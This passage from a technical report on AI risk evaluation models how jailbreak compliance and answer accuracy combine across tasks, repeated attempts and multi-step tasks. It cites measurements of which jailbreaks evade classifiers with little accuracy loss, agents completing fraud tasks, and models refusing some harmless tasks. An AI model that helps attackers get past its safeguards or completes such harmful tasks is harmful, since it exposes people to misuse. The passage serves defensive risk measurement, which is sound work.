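An evaluator should use helpful-only success as the default value of q, and reduce it only with evidence for the same model, attack and task. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend against discounting the risk from jailbroken models without testing the specific combination. Measured losses range from almost nothing to 92%, so no general discount would be safe. The 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 would be too small a discount for most of the jailbroken agents in the preliminary test. The agents' 40% loss would be far too large a discount for an attacker who has the best available jailbreak and only needs questions answered.

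The discount also has to come from the same attack as p, the compliance rate. Suppose helpful-only success is 0.90. Attack A gets compliance on half of its attempts, but its 80% tax lowers success on those attempts to 0.18, so its overall success rate is 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.09. Attack B gets compliance on only a fifth of its attempts but doesn't reduce accuracy, so its overall success rate is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. Combining B's compliance rate with A's tax would give 0.036, a fifth of B's actual success rate.

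A small test justifies only a small reduction from the helpful-only success rate. If that rate is 60% and 20 of 50 jailbroken answers are correct, the best estimate of q is 0.40, a reduction of one third. But the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. A cautious evaluator would use 0.54, which is only 10% below the helpful-only rate. If a new attack appears, q should go back to 0.60 until someone has measured how much that attack reduces success.

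## Checking whether compliance and success vary together

An evaluator who measures p by attacking the guarded model and q on a helpful-only model usually gets two averages over a set of tasks. Multiplying them gives the right overall success rate only if the tasks that get the most compliance are neither easier nor harder for the model than the rest. The product is too low if the model mainly refuses requests it would have handled badly, and too high if it mainly refuses requests it would have handled well.

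For a single task, the chain rule still holds, so the chance of success is pq. The error comes from averaging over tasks that have different values of p and q.

### The covariance term

Write E[x] for the average of x over all tasks. Suppose one task's compliance rate differs from the average by a, and its conditional success differs from the average by b. Then p = E[p] + a and q = E[q] + b, so

pq = E[p]E[q] + E[p]b + E[q]a + ab.

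Over all tasks, a and b each average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear and

E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q).

The covariance of compliance p and success q, Cov(p, q), is the average across tasks of (p − mean p)(q − mean q). It is positive if tasks with above-average compliance tend to have above-average success, and negative if those tasks tend to have below-average success. It is zero if p or q is the same for every task.

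Suppose half of the tasks in a test set are minor and half are severe, with harm in arbitrary units:

| | Minor tasks | Severe tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, p | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Conditional success, q | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Overall success, pq | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Harm if the task succeeds | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Expected harm | 0.72 | 2.00 | 1.36 |

Multiplying the average compliance by the average conditional success gives 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, but the true success rate is 0.37. In each group, p and q are either both 0.35 above their averages or both 0.35 below, so the covariance is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12, which accounts for the whole difference between the product and the true rate.

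Scoring the guarded model's own compliant answers avoids the error. Suppose 1,000 attempts are split evenly between the groups. The model complies with 400 minor tasks and gets 360 right, and it complies with 50 severe tasks and gets 10 right. The pooled conditional success rate is 370/450, or 0.82, and multiplying it by the compliance rate of 0.45 gives 0.37. Because pooling weights each task by how often the model complies with it, the pooled rate equals E[pq]/E[p]. A helpful-only average gives every task the same weight, including tasks that the guarded model almost never attempts.

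Swapping the two values of q reverses the error. If the model succeeds on 20% of the minor tasks it attempts and 90% of the severe ones, the averages are still 0.45 and 0.55 and their product is still 0.25. The true success rate is (0.16 + 0.09)/2, or 0.125, half the estimate.

### Harm and repeated attempts

Even the correct success rate can give a badly wrong figure for harm. In the original example, multiplying 0.37 by the average harm of 50.5 gives 18.7, nearly 14 times the true expected harm of 1.36. Almost all of the successes are on minor tasks, but the average harm comes almost entirely from severe ones. With h for the harm if a task succeeds, the same identity applies:

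E[pqh] = E[pq]E[h] + Cov(pq, h).

Here the covariance is about −17.3. It would be positive if the model complied most and performed best on the severe tasks. If the two groups swapped harm values, expected harm would be 36.0, and the estimate of 18.7 would be too low by nearly half.

These relationships also change with the attacker's effort. Suppose the attacker makes up to 20 independent attempts at each task and stops at the first compliant answer, whether or not it is correct. The chance of getting compliance on a severe task rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.88, while the chance on a minor task rises little because it was already high.

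| | One attempt | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, minor tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Compliance, severe tasks | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Overall success | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Pooled conditional success | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Expected harm | 1.36 | 9.23 |

The success rate rises about 1.5-fold, while expected harm rises about 6.8-fold. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate would miss most of the increase in expected harm.

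Pooled conditional success falls from 0.82 to 0.57, although the model is as good at each task as before. The compliant answers now include many more answers to severe tasks, which the model usually gets wrong. A pooled rate is therefore exact only for the attack and the number of attempts that produced it. Combining the old rate of 0.82 with the new average compliance of 0.94 would give a success rate of 0.77 instead of 0.54. The helpful-only average gives a closer estimate of about 0.52 (0.94 × 0.55), because p hardly varies once an attacker can get compliance on nearly every task, so the covariance is close to zero.

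### Refusals that depend on the request

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so compliance should fall as severity rises. Chen and colleagues tested this on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests, with one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They had a language model rate each request from 0 to 5 for severity and for execution cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk involved in acting on an answer. They calculated the attack success rate for each combination of the two ratings.

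The rate fell as severity rose, and at most severity levels it also fell as cost rose. At severity 3, it was 34.4% at the lowest cost level, 6.9% at the next and zero at the highest. At severity 0, it stayed between 51% and 92% with no clear trend.

If more harmful requests are also harder for a model to answer well, which seems likely, p and q will tend to fall together. Multiplying average p by average q would then understate the overall success rate, while multiplying the overall success rate by average harm would overstate expected harm, as in the example. But the data can't confirm this, because the judge scored only whether each response fulfilled the request. A low fulfillment rate on more harmful requests could mean that the model refused them or that it tried and did poorly.

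A second experiment gives some reason to suspect the latter. Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. In the final layer, the probe found a refusal signal for roughly 10% of requests at severity 1 and about 80% at severities 3 and 5. Across cost levels, the signal was strong for the most costly requests, fairly strong for the least costly, and weakest in between. If gpt-oss works the same way, refusal alone may not explain why its success rate fell so steadily with cost. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models.

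The evidence is also thin for the most severe requests. The four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues rated had average severities between 2.2 and 2.4, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.6. Few requests were near the top of the scale, where an error in p affects expected harm the most.

#### Harm that looks like ordinary use

Refusal depends on how dangerous a request appears, which may differ from how much harm it would do. In their tests of phone-use agents, Sun and colleagues distinguish openly malicious requests, such as writing threats, from requests that look like normal use of an app. Many fraud tasks look normal because they involve sending a message or posting contact details.

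Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% of harassment requests at the first step but only 1.4% of fraud requests. Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%. Almost every agent also completed fraud tasks more often than tasks in any other category. In a test that compared each action with a recorded correct run, Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 52.0% of the fraud tasks and 39.6% of all tasks, and Seed-2.0-Pro completed 46.0% and 27.1%.

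Refusals explain little of this difference. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model that never refused, completed 68.0% of the fraud tasks and 48.6% overall. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fraud tasks being simple, since agents handle ordinary messaging well but have more trouble with the multi-step menus needed to report a competitor or place fake orders. Seed-2.0-Pro completed only 8.3% of the reporting and fake-order tasks.

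For Gemini and Seed, p and q were both higher for fraud than for harassment or for the tasks with complicated menus. The covariance is still small. A large covariance requires both p and q to vary widely, and Gemini's refusal rate varied by at most about seven percentage points between categories. That limits the covariance between categories to about 0.02, however much its ability varied.

Sun and colleagues regard fraud as one of the most harmful categories, and most of the agents rarely refused it and often completed it. For those agents, multiplying overall success by average harm would understate expected harm, whereas the gpt-oss results suggest it would overstate it. GPT-5.4-medium was an exception and refused 41.7% of fraud requests and 51.3% of harassment requests. An evaluator can't assume the direction of the error without checking the specific model and tasks.

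### Whether better evasion costs accuracy

Compliance and success can also be related across attacks. If attacks that are better at getting past safeguards also degraded the model's answers more, an attacker would have to give up some q to gain p, and developers could count on the strongest attacks producing the least useful answers.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this trade-off in three Claude models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and recorded how often the classifier failed to block the exchange. They then compared this evasion rate with the accuracy lost on their harmless benchmarks.

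| Attack | Evasion rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Classifier Injection v1 | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Fibonacci Encoding | 52–92% | About a third |

Most of the other attacks rarely evaded the classifier, whether or not they damaged the answers. Fibonacci Encoding evaded it more often but reduced accuracy, while the attack that evaded it most often reduced accuracy very little. Zhu and colleagues also compared 135 variants of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from a single optimisation run, using Sonnet 4.5 and the GPQA Diamond science questions. The variants that evaded the classifier more often did not reduce accuracy more than the others.

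The evasion rate is not the same as p, because the classifier could also pass a refusal or a garbled answer, and either would count as evasion. With only 25 requests, a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The two measurements come from different questions, so they can't show whether p and q vary together across tasks. But they give a developer good reason not to assume that evading its classifier will make the answers much worse.

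Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation across attacks between the success rate and the jailbreak tax. Some attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. The largest Llama model was a partial exception on biosecurity questions. The attacks that succeeded most often on it, such as PAIR, also had the highest tax, so p and q were negatively related. But they describe this relationship as slight, and they ran only five of their eight attacks on this model. With so few attacks, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

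An attacker can choose the best attack available, so an informed one would use Boundary Point Jailbreaking rather than Fibonacci Encoding. By the table's figures, Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets correct answers past the classifier at least 87% (0.92 × 0.95) as often as an unguarded model would give them. For Fibonacci Encoding, the figure is at most about 62% (0.92 × 0.67).

### Comparing scores with and without an attack

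A change in conditional success under attack can hint at the covariance between p and q. In the running example, where p and q rise together, extra attempts added harder tasks to the compliant set, so pooled conditional success fell. If the values of q were swapped, the same 20 attempts would raise pooled conditional success from 0.28 to 0.53. An evaluator can look for a rise or a fall in published results, even without per-task data.

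The table shows such results for AgentHarm. The first four rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), and the last row comes from Yildirim (2026). The conditional score is the average credit for runs without a refusal, and the last column shows how well each model did on harmless versions of the tasks.

| Model | Refusals: no attack → attack | Conditional score: no attack → attack | Harmless tasks |
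|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% → 13.6% | 90.1% → 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% → 16.7% | 91.0% → 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% → 3.5% | 69.5% → 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% → 41.7% | 72.2% → 77.1% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% → 0.0% | At most 74.4% → 85.3% | 78.0% |

In the 2024 study, the attack reduced the refusal rate by more than 30 percentage points for eight models. The conditional score fell for six of them and rose for two, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Most of these models therefore fit the pattern that a positive covariance between compliance and success would produce.

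DeepSeek 3.2 shows the opposite. Without an attack, its overall harm score was 38.9% and 52.3% of its runs had no refusal, so the runs without a refusal averaged at most 38.9/52.3, or 74.4%. Under the jailbreak it refused nothing and averaged 85.3%. If the jailbreak didn't change how well the model did each task, then 85.3% is its average q over all tasks, and multiplying that by the non-refusal rate gives 0.523 × 0.853, or 0.446. The measured score was 0.389, so the covariance would be about −0.06 and the product about 15% too high.

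#### Other reasons for a change

A jailbreak tax lowers conditional success, as a positive covariance does. In the running example, the drop from 0.82 to 0.57 would look like a tax of 30%, although the true tax is zero. Scores on harmless tasks help separate the two explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well under attack as on harmless tasks, so the attack probably did little to impair its performance. Its score of 91.0% without an attack suggests that it was unusually good at the few harmful tasks it accepted. Without an attack, GPT-4o scored about the same on the harmful tasks it accepted as on harmless ones, but its score fell under attack. A tax, or refusals that the refusal judge didn't detect, seems the better explanation for GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, saw it write a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it.

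Partial credit for refused runs causes a different problem. If an agent does most of a task and then refuses, the conditional score excludes that run. An attack that removes only the final refusal adds the run back with a high score, so the average can rise even if the agent does nothing else differently. For DeepSeek, the 74.4% assumes that refused runs earned no credit. If they did earn some, the score for the other runs would be below 74.4%, and the true rise would be larger than the table implies.

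Refusal-judge errors and small samples can also affect the comparison. Under attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conditional score rose from 37.4% to 80.7% on AgentHarm's private tasks but fell on the public tasks. Without an attack, the conditional score for each set comes from fewer than 40 runs. The model's overall harm score was similar on the two sets (12.0% and 13.5%), but the judge found refusals in 73.5% of the private runs, compared with 85.2% of the public ones. Perhaps it missed some refusals on the private set, which would have counted as failed attempts and lowered the conditional score.

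An evaluator who has the original runs can do better by comparing scores on only the tasks that the model attempted both with and without the attack. If those scores stay the same while the pooled score falls, the attack has led the model to attempt harder tasks. A drop in those scores means the attack has made the model worse at the same tasks.

### Limits when only the overall rates are known

Sometimes a developer publishes only an overall compliance rate, P = E[p], and an overall conditional success rate, Q = E[q], with every task counted equally. The covariance is then unknown, but it can't be arbitrarily large. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so pq never exceeds either of them. Also, (1 − p)(1 − q) can't be negative, which means that pq is at least p + q − 1. Averaging over tasks gives

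max(0, P + Q − 1) ≤ E[pq] ≤ min(P, Q).

In the running example, these bounds are 0 and 0.45. The upper bound also limits how far the product of the averages can understate success. The true rate is at most 1/max(P, Q) times the product, so the possible understatement is small if either rate is high. For a model with P = 0.02 and Q = 0.90, the product is 0.018 and the true rate is at most 0.02, so a cautious evaluator could use 0.02. There is no similar limit on overstatement when P + Q is 1 or less, since the model might fail every task it attempts.

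The bounds assume that Q applies to the tasks under the same attack that produced P. If Q comes from a helpful-only model, a jailbreak tax can push the true success rate below the lower bound. The upper bound still holds as long as the jailbreak doesn't improve the answers.

#### Using the bounds to find mismatched data

If a measured result falls outside the bounds, something other than covariance is wrong. We can run this check for AgentHarm with Yildirim's results, using the share of harmful runs without a refusal as P and the score on harmless versions of the tasks as a stand-in for Q. The bounds apply to average scores as well as probabilities because each run is scored from 0 to 1. None of these runs used a jailbreak.

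| Model | P | Q | P × Q | Bounds | Measured harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 41.5–64.8% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 52.3% | 78.0% | 40.8% | 30.3–52.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.1% | 82.8% | 31.5% | 20.9–38.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 77.4% | 10.1% | 0–13.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 51.1% | 62.3% | 31.8% | 13.4–51.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT 5-mini | 55.7% | 75.0% | 41.8% | 30.7–55.7% | 16.0% |

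For Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2, the product is close to the measured score. Gemini 3 Pro's product is about a third too high, which a negative covariance could explain.

Both GPT models scored below their lower bounds, GPT 5-mini more clearly. It refused 44.3% of the harmful tasks, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 44.3 points, even if it would have got full marks on every task it refused. It scored 59.0 points lower on the harmful tasks than on the harmless versions (95% confidence interval 52.8 to 65.1), so it must have done worse on some of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. GPT 5.2's shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. But the model also refused 11.4% of the harmless tasks, which lowers Q, and correcting for that would raise its lower bound further above its measured score.

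Claude Sonnet 4.5's harm score is above 13.1%, the highest it could be if only runs without a refusal earned credit, so some refused runs must have earned partial credit.

The same check reveals a problem with the usefulness scores that Chen and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 3B. Without a jailbreak, the model's attack success rate on HarmBench was zero, but its usefulness score was 0.36. If that score were an average over all responses, it should also be zero, because a response can't give useful help with a harmful request without complying with it. It can't be an average over successful attacks either, because there were none. The two judges must have counted different things as compliance, so dividing one score by the other doesn't give q. The same calculation for AdvBench is therefore also doubtful, even though the two figures there look compatible.

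### Measuring p and q for each task

The most direct solution is to measure p and q separately for every task, multiply each pair, and average the products. The evaluator can attack the guarded model to get p and run the helpful-only model to get q, adjusting q for any measured jailbreak tax. If the guarded model never complies with a task, the task's q is still worth recording, because a more persistent attacker may get compliance later.

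The estimates of p and q for each task don't have to be precise. If they come from separate runs, their random errors are independent, so the average of the products is unbiased even with only a few runs per task. The correlation coefficient is less reliable because noise in the estimates biases it towards zero. An evaluator who multiplies the averages because the correlation looks weak may be misled by this noise.

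With 40 tasks, the sample correlation between compliance and success has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. Failing to find a correlation is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Using the product of compliance and success for each task avoids having to decide whether the two are correlated.

Evaluators also need to weight each task by how often attackers are likely to attempt it. Chen and colleagues identified harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations and assigned them average execution costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average in standard benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. If p and q both depend on execution cost, a benchmark with too many high-cost requests gives the wrong averages and may also give the wrong covariance.

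#### Grouping tasks by hazard

If there is too little data for each task, the evaluator can group the tasks by hazard, multiply the average p and q within each group, and combine the groups. In the running example, separating minor from severe tasks gives the exact success rate and expected harm, because p and q don't vary within either group.

Grouping the tasks also tightens the bounds on expected harm. If the evaluator knows only that P is 0.45, Q is 0.55, and half of the tasks have a harm of 100, expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 45. It would reach 45 if the model complied only on severe tasks and always did them correctly. With separate rates for the two groups, the range is 0.35 to 5.4.

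Some covariance may remain within a group. Suppose half of the severe tasks have p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, while the model always refuses the other half and couldn't do them anyway. The group averages are still 0.1 and 0.2, but the group's true success rate is 0.04, twice their product. Expected harm over all tasks would be 2.36 instead of 1.36. Dividing the severe tasks by difficulty as well therefore helps. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, to avoid picking ones that give a convenient answer.

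When only summary figures are available, harm-weighted averages of p and q are much better than plain averages. In the running example, the harm-weighted averages are 0.107 for compliance and 0.207 for conditional success. Multiplying their product by the average harm of 50.5 gives about 1.1, reasonably close to the true value of 1.36.

#### Estimating the uncertainty

A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test set. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. The evaluator has to resample each task's p, q and harm together, because resampling them separately would remove the covariance.

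Yildirim used this method to compare results on the same 176 tasks under different conditions. The jailbreak raised DeepSeek 3.2's harm score by 46.4 points, with an interval of 39.2 to 53.5. Resampling individual attempts instead of tasks would usually make the interval too narrow, because even 100 attempts at one task provide no information about how the model does on another. For the same reason, an evaluator using AgentHarm should keep the four versions of each base task together when resampling. The 264 public tasks in the 2024 study came from 66 base tasks.

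A bootstrap can't make up for a lack of severe tasks. If only 3 of 60 tasks are severe, about 5% of the resampled sets will contain none of them, and the expected harm estimated from those sets will be close to zero. Resampling separately within each hazard group prevents this, but the estimate for severe harm still depends on three tasks, and only testing more severe tasks would make it reliable.

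## Combining the factors over repeated attempts and multi-step tasks

For one attempt at one task, the chance of a working answer is pq. Over many attempts, the chance also depends on whether the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and on whether the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If a task has several steps, the chance of completing it also depends on whether one jailbreak works for all of them.

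The formulas below that combine p and q are original derivations from the chain rule, not published results. They assume that p and q stay fixed across attempts at a task, that attempts are independent unless stated otherwise, and that the attacker can always recognise a refusal.

### Three cases for repeated attempts

Suppose that p = 0.02, q = 0.3 and the attacker makes up to N = 100 attempts. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer keeps going until one arrives. Each attempt produces one with probability pq = 0.006, so the chance of success is

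1 − (1 − pq)^N = 1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%.

An attacker who can't judge the answers stops at the first compliant one and uses it. The chance of getting a compliant answer is 87%, and the chance that it is correct is q, so the chance of success is

[1 − (1 − p)^N] × q = 0.87 × 0.3 ≈ 26%.

Both calculations treat correctness as a new draw each time, but the model may be consistently able or unable to do the task. In that case, q = 0.3 is the chance that the model can do the task, and if it can, every compliant answer is correct. The attacker succeeds if the model can do the task and complies at least once, which again has a probability of 26%. Checking answers can't raise this figure, because a model that can't do the task will never produce a correct one.

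| Attempts | At least one compliant answer | Success if errors vary and the attacker can check | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 45% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 30% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for ten attempts but matters much more for 1,000. An evaluator who measures compliance over N attempts and multiplies it by q gets the values in the last column, which are too low when answers vary between attempts and the attacker can check them.

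Real models fall between the two extremes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data from METR, a research non-profit that runs AI agents several times on each of its software tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), they found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an older model, Llama 3 8B, solved the average maths problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. The model solved only 61% in ten tries, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

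This agreement between runs need not mean that one run influences another. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found no sign of dependence between five runs on the same coding problem, although its checks were limited because all the runs came from a single batch. The simpler explanation is that each task has its own q, so an evaluator should apply the formula to each task separately before averaging. For example, if q is 0.9 for a quarter of the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, the average is 0.3, but an attacker who can check succeeds on 35% of tasks within 100 attempts, not the 45% that using the average q would give.

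### What the attacker can check

Most attackers can check answers to some extent, but not perfectly. Iyengar gives a formula for this situation, developed for ordinary maths and coding problems. Let s be the chance that an attempt produces an answer that passes the check, and let a be the chance that it produces one that passes and is correct. Someone who uses the first answer to pass succeeds within N attempts with probability

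(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The fraction a/s is the share of passing answers that are correct, and the probability of success cannot exceed it, however many attempts the attacker makes. The formula covers both kinds of attacker above. With a perfect check, a and s both equal pq. With no check, every compliant answer passes, so a = pq and s = p.

For an imperfect check, let t be the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. Then a = pqt and s = p[qt + (1 − q)f]. If t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the attacker in the example succeeds 37% of the time, and could never exceed 66%. If the check instead passes half of all answers, whether or not they are correct, the attacker succeeds only 19% of the time. This is worse than not checking, because the attacker discards half of the compliant answers without learning anything about which are correct.

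#### Software that the attacker can test

An attacker who can run code against a copy of the target can check almost perfectly whether an attempt worked, so 1 − (1 − pq)^N is a reasonable default. This estimate will be too high if the copy differs from the real target or the test is poor. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by a stronger one, even with unlimited tries.

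Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones are harder for a checker to catch. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. In the formula, f and q both rise with ability, so an evaluator should measure f again for each new model.

#### Advice that a novice cannot judge

The 26% formula fits better when the attacker cannot test the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, points out that novices may not know enough to recognise wrong or incomplete answers or to decide what to ask next.

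Asking other models to check answers may not help much. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers from Llama 3.1 70B, and a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were judged correct by at least six of them. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate on these problems by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. These are older models, but the same mechanism would apply to newer ones, because extra judgements help only if the judges tend to make different mistakes.

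Success rates from tests with real novices already reflect whatever checking the novices manage to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator could use a figure like this as q in the formula for an attacker who can't check answers. Using it in 1 − (1 − pq)^N would wrongly assume that the novice can also tell which of the answers they would have submitted are correct.

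#### Actions whose failure exposes the attacker

Some attackers can find out whether an answer works only by acting on it, and a failed action may get them caught. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated attempts assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. The formulas therefore do not apply to these attackers.

Suppose the attacker acts on every compliant answer, and each failure has probability d of exposing the attacker and ending the attack. Iyengar's formula still works, with t = 1 and d in place of f, because exposure ends the search just as being fooled by a wrong answer does. In the running example, the chance of success is 45% if no failures lead to exposure, 34% if half do, and 26% if all do.

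The same software can therefore require different formulas. An attacker who tests it offline on a copy can retry freely, while one who tries it on a monitored network may get only one chance. Tests on undefended networks can't measure d. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that could help by running the same attacking agent on the same simulated network with and without AI defenders.

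Exposure also affects how many attempts an attacker will want to make. If every failure leads to exposure, acting on an answer with q = 0.3 is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 2.3 times the loss from getting caught (0.7/0.3). Stroebl and colleagues found a similar effect when they assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when attempts were free, and for weak models it could be zero. An evaluator who assumes thousands of attempts may be describing an attack that no sensible attacker would carry out.

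### Tasks with several steps

Many harmful tasks need a series of correct answers. Suppose a task has k steps, the attacker gets one try at each, and the task fails unless the model complies and is correct every time. If each step needs its own jailbreak and all the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing the task is (pq)^k. If one universal jailbreak opens every step, the attacker has to get past the safeguards only once, and the chance is p × q^k. With p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and k = 5,

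(pq)^k = 0.45^5 ≈ 1.8%,

p × q^k = 0.5 × 0.59 ≈ 30%.

The universal jailbreak makes success 16 times as likely, although the model is no more capable and no more likely to comply at the first step.

Most jailbreaks probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Let r be the chance that a jailbreak works on the next step if it has worked on every step so far. The chance of completing the task is then p × r^(k−1) × q^k, which is 19% in the example if r = 0.9. An evaluator can measure r by using the same jailbreak on a series of steps, but not by testing each step in a separate conversation.

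Some steps look harmless and the model never refuses them, so fewer than k steps may need a jailbreak. If only two of the five steps need separate jailbreaks, the chance of success is 0.5^2 × 0.9^5, or about 15%.

#### Retrying a step

These figures change a great deal if the attacker can check each step before going on to the next. With up to n tries per step, separate jailbreaks, and errors that vary from try to try, the chance of completing the task is

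[1 − (1 − pq)^n]^k.

Three tries per step raise the chance of completing the task from 1.8% to 40%. If the attacker can check only the finished task, three complete runs also use up to 15 tries, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 5.4%. Checking each step helps much more because a mistake doesn't waste the correct work before it.

With a universal jailbreak and three tries per step, the result is just under 50%. Almost all of the remaining protection comes from p, the chance that the jailbreak works at all, and little comes from the model's 10% error rate. A developer in this position should therefore concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks.

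#### Whether the chance of failure stays constant

Using q^k assumes that the model is equally likely to fail at each step and that one failure ruins the task. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a similar assumption fitted METR's early results well. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, which implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

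If an agent's failure rate were constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that such results can't establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no evidence of a decline, and for five leading models in METR's older data it suggested a rising failure rate. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

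Measuring success on the whole task is therefore safer than calculating it from a single step. An evaluator can run the helpful-only model from start to finish and use the share of complete successes in place of q^k. This also counts runs in which the model corrects its own mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

### Needing one success or needing all of them

Repeated attempts at one step call for the probability that *any* attempt succeeds. A series of steps calls for the probability that they *all* succeed. Standard agent benchmarks have a measure for each, pass@k for any of k attempts and pass^k for all k. If an agent succeeds in c out of n independent runs of a task, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates them as

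pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in ten runs, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 92%, while the chance that all three succeed is about 8%.

A model can look very safe or very unsafe depending on whether a jailbreak must work every time or only once to count as successful. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that five attempts in a row will. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works every time. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but it would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one answer.

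Their main results also don't show how often jailbreaks fail when repeated. The measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, but the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge. The drop was therefore caused by inconsistent verdicts from the judge, not by the model sometimes refusing.

#### Attempts that share a cause of failure

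Attempts often succeed or fail together because they share a cause. For example, a patch can stop every use of a jailbreak, and a gap in the model's knowledge can spoil every answer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one attempt succeeds and more likely that all of them do, compared with independent attempts that have the same average success rate.

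Repeating a single wording of a request tends to work less often than trying many wordings, because the same cause can make every repeat fail. When every step of a task has to succeed, a shared cause helps the attacker instead. Suppose the developer is equally likely to have patched a jailbreak or not, and the model's chance of complying at each step, p, is 0.9 without the patch and 0.1 with it, averaging 0.5. The chance that the model complies at all five steps of a task is then about 30%, compared with 3% if the steps were independent.

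The universal jailbreak is the extreme version of this for compliance, and a model that simply can or can't do the task is the extreme version for correctness. For the five-step task with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the possible combinations are:

| | Errors independent at each step | Model can do every step or none |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jailbreak for each step | (pq)^k = 1.8% | p^k × q = 2.8% |
| One jailbreak for all steps | p × q^k = 30% | pq = 45% |

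So assuming independence overstates the risk when the attacker needs only one success, but understates it when every step has to succeed. If an evaluator doesn't know how much the steps depend on each other, 1.8% is not a cautious estimate.

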